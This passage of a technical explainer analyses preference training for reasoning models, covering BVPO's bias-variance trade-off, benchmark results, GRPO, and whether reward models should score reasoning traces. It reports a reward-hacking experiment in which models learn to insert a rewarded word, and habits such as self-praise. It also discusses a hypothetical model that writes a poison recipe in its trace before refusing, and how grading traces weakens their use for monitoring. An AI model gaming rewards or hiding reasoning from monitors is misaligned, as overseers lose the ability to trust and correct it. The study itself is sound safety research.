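This problem can be partly avoided at the first update. If the recorded traces come from the reference's own posterior, the single-trace gradient is unbiased at that point, and its average over many pairs approaches the marginal gradient. A developer could also average the empty-trace gradient over many pairs and use the difference between the two averages to estimate the empty-trace gradient's bias. The estimate would become less reliable as the policy moved away from the reference, but it would at least show whether 0.5 was a reasonable starting value.

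### Batch size

The best weight also depends on how many pairs go into each update, because averaging over a batch reduces the variance but does not change the bias. The next table shows this effect for the one-entry gradient, assuming that its variances are for a single pair and that the pairs are independent.

| Pairs per batch | Best $\alpha$ | Error at best $\alpha$ | Error at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Single trace only | Empty trace only |
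|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1.125 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 128 | 0.89 | 0.028 | 0.071 | 0.031 | 0.252 |

The equal mixture is optimal for a batch of 15 pairs. With 128 pairs, the batch size in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, it has more than twice the error of the single-trace gradient. The optimiser's momentum also averages gradients over several updates, which further favours the single-trace gradient because it is unbiased.

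These numbers depend entirely on the bias and variance chosen for the example. A real single-trace gradient could be so noisy that a batch of 128 barely helps, or the empty-trace gradient could have little bias. Whether mixing makes an update more accurate depends on how the variance left after batching compares with the squared bias. A large ratio between two variances, such as the one in log-probability that Zhu and colleagues measured for their 7-billion-parameter model, is not enough to determine this.

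### The convergence bound

The remaining theorems connect the error of each gradient to the outcome of training. They concern plain gradient descent with $K$ steps of size $\eta$. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the gradient of the marginal loss can change as the parameters move, and let $\eta$ be at most $1/L$. If the squared bias never exceeds $b_{\max}^2$ and the variance never exceeds $v_{\max}$, then

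$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_m(\theta_k)\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2\Delta}{\eta K} + b_{\max}^2 + v_{\max}\,\eta L$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the marginal loss starts above its lowest value. The left side is the average squared size of the true gradient during training, which is small when the policy spends most of its time near a point where the marginal loss is flat. The first term on the right shrinks as training goes on. The other two form a floor that more steps cannot lower.

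Zhu and colleagues adapted this bound from existing work on gradient descent with biased gradients. They showed that if $\eta L = 1$, the weight with the lowest mean squared error also minimises each step's contribution to the floor.

That condition uses the largest step the theorem allows. A smaller step reduces the variance term but not the bias term, so the best mix puts more weight on the single-trace gradient. In the one-entry example with one pair per batch, that weight rises from 0.11 at $\eta L = 1$ to 0.41 at $\eta L = 0.1$ and 0.86 at $\eta L = 0.01$. The learning rate in the experiments rose during the first tenth of training and then fell along a cosine curve, so $\eta L$ did not stay at 1. AdamW also takes different steps from plain gradient descent, and Zhu and colleagues do not estimate $L$.

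Even a smaller bound on the floor would not prove faster learning, because the bound is an upper limit on the gradient's size and actual training may stay well below it. The theorems give a reason to try mixing the gradients, but the case for BVPO in practice depends on the experiments.

### Results on chat benchmarks

The experiments used two sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and the newer DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. All three learned to reason by imitating traces. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and each model trained for one epoch.

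Zhu and colleagues compared BVPO with DPO and SimPO, tuning each method's settings separately. SimPO is a related method that needs no reference policy. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two outputs and requires the preferred output's average to be higher by a set margin.

GPT-4o judged the final answers on both chat benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, it compared them with answers from an early version of GPT-4. The table gives win rates with the trace switched on and off.

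| Model | Training | Arena-Hard, on | AlpacaEval 2, on | Arena-Hard, off | AlpacaEval 2, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 16.3% | 15.7% | 16.7% | 15.2% |
| 7B | SimPO | 19.0% | 17.8% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| 7B | DPO | 19.1% | 18.3% | 17.7% | 19.3% |
| 7B | BVPO | 24.2% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| 1.5B | None | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| 1.5B | SimPO | 5.5% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 1.5B | DPO | 5.1% | 6.4% | 7.2% | 7.8% |
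| 1.5B | BVPO | 8.7% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| 8B | None | 65.4% | 48.7% | 65.2% | 37.5% |
| 8B | SimPO | 69.2% | 49.1% | 62.1% | 41.2% |
| 8B | DPO | 68.7% | 48.9% | 61.6% | 40.3% |
| 8B | BVPO | 71.5% | 50.6% | 66.8% | 46.6% |

BVPO has the highest score in every column for every model. The gains are large for the 7-billion-parameter model and smaller for the others. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about two points, and the 8-billion-parameter model's 2.3-point lead over SimPO could by itself be chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why BVPO leads for every model on every test.

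Longer answers account for some of BVPO's lead over the better baseline. AlpacaEval 2 has a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. With the trace on, this adjustment reduces the lead from 7.8 to 5.1 points for the 7-billion model, from 2.2 to 1.0 for the 1.5-billion model and from 1.5 to 1.0 for the 8-billion model. With the trace off, the adjustment increases the lead for the 8-billion model from 5.4 to 6.9 points, so length cannot explain the lead in general.

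The baselines improved surprisingly little. With the trace on, DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.6 points. In *Thinking LLMs*, one round of DPO with generic thoughts raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 15.5 points, using the same reward model and UltraFeedback prompts. Noise from long traces might explain the difference, but *Thinking LLMs* also trained for ten epochs and started from a different kind of model. Baselines that have learned so little leave plenty of room for any additional training signal to help.

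### Results on mathematics

The next table gives accuracy on six mathematics tests with the trace on. Scores for both AIME years and AMC are averages over 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 56.3 | 40.3 | 79.7 | 89.2 | 40.1 | 57.5 | 60.5 |
| 7B | DPO | 55.0 | 40.7 | 80.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
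| 7B | BVPO | 58.4 | 41.0 | 81.2 | 89.4 | 43.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| 1.5B | None | 28.6 | 21.7 | 62.2 | 81.8 | 29.0 | 44.9 | 44.7 |
| 1.5B | DPO | 31.7 | 23.4 | 64.9 | 84.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 | 47.8 |
| 1.5B | BVPO | 34.4 | 24.4 | 65.1 | 83.0 | 35.3 | 50.1 | 48.7 |
| 8B | None | 73.1 | 66.0 | 91.8 | 96.4 | 47.1 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| 8B | DPO | 73.6 | 65.9 | 91.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| 8B | BVPO | 76.3 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 96.8 | 46.7 | 76.9 | 76.1 |

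SimPO averaged 60.4, 45.9 and 75.2 on the three models. Zhu and colleagues emphasise BVPO's gain of up to 4.0 points over the starting model, which is the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rise from 44.7 to 48.7. Ordinary DPO raised the same model's score by 3.1 points. BVPO's average is 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than DPO's, and BVPO scored higher in 14 of the 18 individual comparisons. DPO did better on MATH-500 with all three models.

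The largest differences are on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. For that reason, *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026), a study of which preference pairs are worth training on, averages eight runs on it. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the two smaller gains, at 2.7 points, are each worth less than one problem. Repeating each problem 32 times gives a precise score on these 30 problems, but it cannot show how well the result would carry over to other problems.

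It is also unclear why training on chat pairs would improve mathematics. *Decomposing the Delta*, which varies the models that write the preferred and rejected traces, notes that researchers understand little about which properties of preference data improve reasoning. If the gains are real, less noisy gradients may explain them, but BVPO also changes the data.

### Whether lower variance explains the gains

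Zhu and colleagues conclude that trace noise is a major bottleneck in aligning reasoning models, and their results offer some support. With the trace on, BVPO's lead over the better baseline on Arena-Hard is 5.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.2 for the 1.5-billion model and 2.3 for the 8-billion model. The models rank in the same order by their variance ratios for log-probability and by BVPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2.

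Three models would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six. The order also depends on how the lead is measured, because a rise from 5.5% to 8.7% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 69.2% to 71.5%. Measured as an increase in the odds of winning on Arena-Hard, BVPO's lead is 64% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 35% for the 7-billion model and 12% for the 8-billion model, so the smallest model has the largest lead.

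A simpler explanation is that BVPO trains on more data and trains the model directly to write good answers. For each prompt, it uses a second pair with empty traces. In the earlier wine example, the traces supplied 33 of the 35.6 points of margin in the single-trace loss. With the same answers and empty traces, the whole margin would come from the answers. The model may learn more about writing answers and apply what it learns in both modes.

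The scores with the trace off fit this explanation. With the trace on, BVPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 7.9 points on Arena-Hard and 10.4 on AlpacaEval 2. With it off, the gains were nearly the same, at 7.8 and 10.0. For the 8-billion-parameter model, BVPO's lead over the better baseline was larger with the trace off on both benchmarks (4.7 points compared with 2.3 on Arena-Hard). DPO on pairs with traces lowered that model's trace-off score on Arena-Hard by 3.6 points, while BVPO trained the trace-off mode directly and avoided the loss. These results don't rule out a benefit from lower variance, since a less noisy gradient could also improve answers in both modes.

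The 8-billion model's settings complicate the comparison further, because the search selected $\beta = 0.1$ for BVPO and 0.01 for DPO. Tuning each method separately is fair for finding the better method, but the difference in $\beta$ also changes how closely the policy has to follow the reference and how much each gradient contributes to the mixture. With $\beta = 0.01$, the wine pair with traces has a DPO weight of 0.41 after the small update described earlier, and a trace-free pair with the same answers has a weight of 0.49. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are 0.03 and 0.44. The nominal $\alpha$ is still 0.5, but the pair with long traces has about a sixteenth of the other pair's weight.

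Training sequences were limited to 4,096 tokens, while the models could write up to 8,192 tokens in the chat tests and 32,768 in the mathematics tests. If training truncated or dropped long outputs, this would hurt DPO more than BVPO, because half of BVPO's loss comes from responses without traces, which are much more likely to fit within the limit. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many outputs exceeded it.

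The BVPO experiments also do not measure the variance of the gradients before or after mixing. Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured it for diffusion language models and found that much lower variance improved Arena-Hard results only slightly. The noise has a different cause in those models, but the result makes it harder to assume that a less noisy gradient produces better chat answers.

ArmoRM chose the training pairs and GPT-4o judged the results, with no human taking part in the preference judgments. The experiments therefore show that training with BVPO on one model's preferences produces responses that another model rates favorably. Human raters might agree with those ratings, but they might also notice faults that both models miss.

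A few more runs could separate these explanations. Training with $\alpha = 0$ and then testing with the trace on would show how much of the gain comes from the trace-free pairs alone. DPO on two sets of pairs with traces would control for the amount of data, just as *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* compares its selected pairs with a random subset of the same size. Giving the answer tokens more weight in the single-trace loss would test whether the trace tokens were simply outweighing them.

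The most direct test of the variance explanation would be to run DPO with batches of 512 pairs instead of 128. This cuts trace noise to a quarter, the same reduction as $\alpha = 0.5$, without adding bias from the second mode. The developer would need four times as many pairs to keep the number of updates the same, or could compare the two methods on gradient accuracy alone. If DPO then matched BVPO, noise would be the likely cause of DPO's poor results. Estimates from several traces per answer are another untested alternative. No other group appears to have published a replication of BVPO or any of these comparisons.

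## Reinforcement learning with a reward on the answer

DPO needs the probability of an answer only because it expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities instead of using a reward model. A developer who keeps the reward model, as in RLHF, can avoid summing over traces. This need not require an extra model, since *Thinking LLMs* and Zhu and colleagues already used a reward model to rank answers for DPO.

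### Why one sampled trace is enough

Leaving the KL penalty aside, the aim is to maximise the average reward of the policy's answers:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y) = \sum_{r,y} \pi_\theta(r, y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

The first sum contains the marginal probability of each answer, but not its logarithm. The sum over traces can therefore move to the outside, where sampling can replace it. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

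$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{r,y} R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(r,y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{(r,y) \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r,y \mid x)\big]$$

The policy gradient method samples one trace and one answer from the model, scores the answer with the reward model, and multiplies the gradient of the joint log-probability of the trace and answer by that score. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward, even if many other traces could have led to the same answer.

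This agrees with the formula from Phan and colleagues, because when the policy writes a trace and then its own answer, the trace is a sample from the posterior over traces given that answer. JEPO doesn't get such a sample, because its dataset fixes the answer in advance.

The estimate is exactly unbiased only for fresh samples from the current policy. In *DeepSeek-R1*, each round generates 8,192 outputs and splits them into 16 batches, so the later batches come from a slightly outdated policy. The method reweights each output by the ratio of its joint probabilities under the new and old policies, and clips that ratio for stability, which adds some bias. The estimate is also unbiased only with respect to the reward model's score, so if the reward model overrates long lists, the policy gradient will push the model towards long lists.

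The usual KL penalty covers the whole output, so it still constrains the trace. Estimating it requires only the joint log-ratios of sampled outputs, whereas a penalty on answers alone would again require the logarithm of a marginal probability.

### Where the variance returns

In the model with traces A and B, suppose the preferred answer receives a reward of 1 and the rejected answer receives 0, and training again changes only the log-odds of choosing A. At the first update, the gradient of the trace's log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The true gradient of the average reward is 0.15. The table shows how estimates from a single output vary around this value.

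| Estimate | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of 1 and 0 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Rewards of 11 and 10 | 0.15 | 5.25 |
| Either pair of rewards, minus their average | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The same, with an exact sum over traces | 0.15 | 0 |

Adding ten points to every reward does not change any preferences under Bradley–Terry, but it makes the estimate about 16 times noisier. Subtracting a baseline, here the average reward, removes that noise without adding bias. The remaining 0.20 comes entirely from which trace the model sampled. Reinforcement learning therefore avoids the bias of single-trace DPO but still has much of its noise.

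Longer traces add more variance to the gradient estimate because one score multiplies the gradient of every token. In the wine example, the score of the short answer applies equally to its 60 tokens and to the 900 trace tokens before them. Each sampled token's gradient averages zero given the preceding text, so the tokens' contributions are uncorrelated and their variances add up. If trace and answer tokens are equally uncertain and we ignore how the score varies, the trace contributes about 15 times as much variance as the answer.

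GRPO gets its baseline by sampling a group of outputs for the same prompt. In DeepSeek-AI's version, output $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{sd}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

which replaces the raw score in the gradient. Four answers to the wine question with scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1 would get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Averaging over the group reduces the noise further. Because the mean includes each output's own score, the expected gradient before the division is slightly too small, by one-eighth for a group of eight, but its direction is right.

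Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier with a reward model than with right-or-wrong marks. Scores of 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98 would produce the same advantages as the four scores above, although such small differences may be noise in the reward model. With right-or-wrong marks, many groups have identical rewards and therefore zero advantage, and *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) excludes these groups from its analysis. A reward model's scores rarely tie exactly, so few of its groups have zero advantage.

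Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the final reward from the text so far, which gives each token its own baseline. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this is a poor fit for long traces, because the second network is usually about as large as the policy and because predicting the reward is very hard when a model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a test on mathematics, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's $\lambda$ setting was at its common default of 0.95, and nearly as well when $\lambda$ was 1. The direct weight of the final reward shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ for each token back from the end, so at 0.95 a token 100 places from the end gets only 0.6% of the full weight and otherwise depends on the second network's predictions.

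### Thinking and non-thinking chat models

Bhaskar and colleagues ran the broadest test of this approach on chat, calling it Reinforcement Learning with Model-rewarded Thinking. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained each model to imitate about 6,000 responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash so that it learned the format. They then trained it with GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from real conversations, sampling eight responses per prompt. Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored only the answers.

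Each thinking model had a control that was first trained to imitate the same Gemini answers without the traces, then given the same subsequent training without thinking. The table shows the average score across three chat benchmarks: WildBench (−100 to 100), AlpacaEval 2 (0 to 100) and Arena-Hard v2 (0 to 100).

| Starting model | Trace | Imitation only | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
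| Llama base | No | 7.1 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| Llama base | Yes | 11.5 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| Qwen base | No | 12.0 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen base | Yes | 18.8 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama instruct | No | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 |
| Llama instruct | Yes | 19.4 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen instruct | No | 17.1 | 21.3 | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen instruct | Yes | 21.1 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 39.2 |

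After GRPO, the thinking models scored 3.3 to 8.2 points higher than their controls. But the two base models already had this lead after imitation, and it shrank during reinforcement learning. Only the instruction-tuned models gained more from GRPO with a trace than without one.

GRPO beat DPO for every model. Averaged over the four models, DPO trailed by 12.2 points with a reasoning trace and 11.3 without one. If sampled traces were the main reason DPO did worse, the gap should be much larger with a trace, so most of it must have another cause. One possible cause is stale data. Both methods generated about 60,000 responses, but DPO drew all of its responses from the initial model before training, while GRPO drew new ones as the policy changed.

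This comparison is weaker evidence about models with very long traces, because the thinking model in the main Llama base run wrote only about 260 tokens before its answer. Those tokens did matter, since cutting the trace off at 127 tokens lowered the chat average from 35.4 to 27.2, and prompting the model to continue past 512 raised it to 37.5. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained OpenThinker2-7B, which had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and is the closest case to the models Zhu and colleagues used. The gain was similarly modest, with its average over the chat and creative writing tests rising from 37.4 to 40.5.

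The choice of reward model mattered more than the presence of a trace. For the Llama base model with thinking, the chat average after GRPO was 39.0 with a newer version of Skywork but only 14.8 with ArmoRM. ArmoRM also ranked the training pairs for BVPO and its DPO baseline, so a weak judge may partly explain why DPO improved those models so little. That cannot be the full explanation, because *Thinking LLMs* made large gains with the same judge.

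#### Creative writing, mathematics and instructions

On a creative writing test scored from 0 to 100, thinking helped three of the four models after GRPO. The Llama instruct model had the best score, 84.3, compared with 83.6 for its control. The Llama base model scored 84.2 without thinking and 80.9 with it.

The next table gives accuracy on MATH-500. The chat prompts and the reward model had little to do with mathematics.

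| Starting model | Imitation, no trace | GRPO, no trace | Imitation, trace | GRPO, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 13.0% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 19.4% |
| Qwen base | 60.8% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama instruct | 28.8% | 50.6% | 40.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen instruct | 54.0% | 65.8% | 62.6% | 65.0% |

GRPO improved on the imitation stage in all eight runs, but the control finished ahead of the thinking model in three of the four pairs. Some of the improvement only made up for losses during imitation. Qwen instruct had scored 74.6% before imitating Gemini, and neither the thinking model nor the control got back to that level. When trained on an equal mix of chat and mathematics prompts, the thinking Llama base model scored 24.0% on MATH-500, close to the 24.7% it reached on mathematics alone, but it scored 39.0 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 52.3 on chat prompts alone.

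Instruction following, as measured by IFEval, got worse during GRPO in seven of the eight runs, and the thinking Llama instruct model's score dropped from 72.3 to 57.1. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which cannot reliably detect whether an answer obeys a rule such as avoiding commas. Rewarding preferred answers evidently does not restore this ability by itself, so developers who want it probably have to add rewards that a program can check, as the Olmo 3 team did.

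#### Human ratings and reward hacking

Other language models assigned most of these chat scores, so Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a blind human evaluation on 50 WildBench prompts. Among the GRPO-trained versions of the Llama base model, the thinking version beat the non-thinking version in 62% of comparisons. It also beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 60%. With only 50 prompts, two equally good models would produce a split at least as lopsided as 62 to 38 about one time in eight, so the result agrees with the automatic judges but adds little evidence.

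One experiment tested whether thinking makes a model more likely to exploit a faulty reward. It added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The table shows how often the word appeared.

| Training step | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Both models eventually used the word almost every time, but the thinking model reached that point about 30 steps sooner. Training with the ordinary reward model also had side effects. Responses grew by about 170 words with or without thinking. The non-thinking model added 6.8 bullet points per response and the thinking model added 3.1. Self-praise, such as announcing a comprehensive response, rose by 22 percentage points with thinking and 11 without. Closing offers of further help rose by 23 points with thinking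 and 18 without.

Even an accurate gradient produces these habits when the reward model rewards something that people may not like. GRPO reaches high scores faster than DPO in these experiments, which makes an error in the reward more harmful.

### DeepSeek-R1's preference stage

DeepSeek-AI used the same kind of reward on a far larger model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a helpfulness reward model that scores only the final summary and was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the responses instead of people doing so. It judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek-AI kept only pairs whose average scores clearly differed. Preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the dataset, which limits the usual bias towards long answers.

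The safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. It scored the whole response, including the reasoning trace. But each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety set, and its responses received only that set's reward, so the safety model never scored the traces for helpfulness prompts.

DeepSeek-AI also rewarded all traces for the share of their words that were in the target language, because the model tended to mix languages. The company accepted a slight loss of performance to make the traces easier for people to read.

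The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and combined these rewards with rule-based ones for mathematics, code and logic. General prompts and preference rewards were used only in the last 400 steps, because training on them for longer risked reward hacking. The table compares this stage with the earlier one, which used only reasoning tasks. A round of imitation training separated the two stages.

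| Benchmark | Before reasoning stage | After reasoning stage | Before final stage | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The reasoning stage improved mathematics and code but had little effect on chat, and the final stage did the reverse. The preference reward is therefore probably the source of the 25-point gain on AlpacaEval 2, although DeepSeek-AI did not run the final stage without that reward. The Arena-Hard gain is harder to interpret because DeepSeek-V3 had compared the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the reward model learned to predict judgments similar to the benchmark's.

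*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on open reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, describes a similar stage with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. A program removes everything up to the marker that closes the trace, so the reward model receives only the question and the answer. If a response reaches the limit of about 12,000 tokens before that marker, the reward model receives the entire unfinished text, which usually scores low because the reward model's training data contained no unfinished traces. This rule rewards finishing the trace within the limit, even though the content of a finished trace is not scored.

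### What the reward should see

Training changes the trace even when the reward model does not see it, because the trace's tokens receive the same advantage as the answer's. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* gives a measured example with Qwen3-8B, which has separate thinking and non-thinking modes. Rewarding only correct final answers moved the model towards its thinking mode. In a test of a single gradient step, reinforcing correct responses and penalising wrong ones each had this effect.

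For helpfulness, the evidence favours scoring the answer alone. When Bhaskar and colleagues let the reward model read the thinking as well, the Llama base model's average over seven benchmarks after GRPO fell from 42.1 to 36.4, and its Arena-Hard v2 score fell from 15.9 to 9.2. They attribute this to the reward model being poorly calibrated for such text. The experiment does not rule out using a judge designed for traces. In one of Liu and colleagues' baselines, a judge is told to ignore the final answer and rate the trace from "very poor" to "excellent", on points such as whether it shows an understanding of the user's intent and avoids unsupported assumptions. The judge is also told not to reward length for its own sake.

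The case for scoring the trace is strongest for harmful content. If someone asks for help making a poison, the model might work out a recipe in its trace and then politely refuse. A safety score based on the refusal would be high, so the policy gradient would make both the recipe and the refusal more likely. Because DeepSeek-AI publishes its models, anyone running them can read the trace. A reward on the whole response at least penalises the recipe.

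However, rewarding traces can make them less informative about the model's reasoning, because a model can earn the reward by writing acceptable text without changing how it reaches its answers. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026, reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning, so that developers can still use it to monitor the model. OpenAI had accidentally broken this rule in some training runs for recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of that mistake, including its evidence that the traces remained useful for monitoring.

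A company that hides raw traces from its users has less need to train the model to keep harmful content out of the traces. It can scan them and withhold a response when it finds such content, without using the scan results as a reward. A developer who releases the model's parameters cannot control what people see this way, so they must either train on the trace or accept that some traces will contain harmful content that the answer leaves out.
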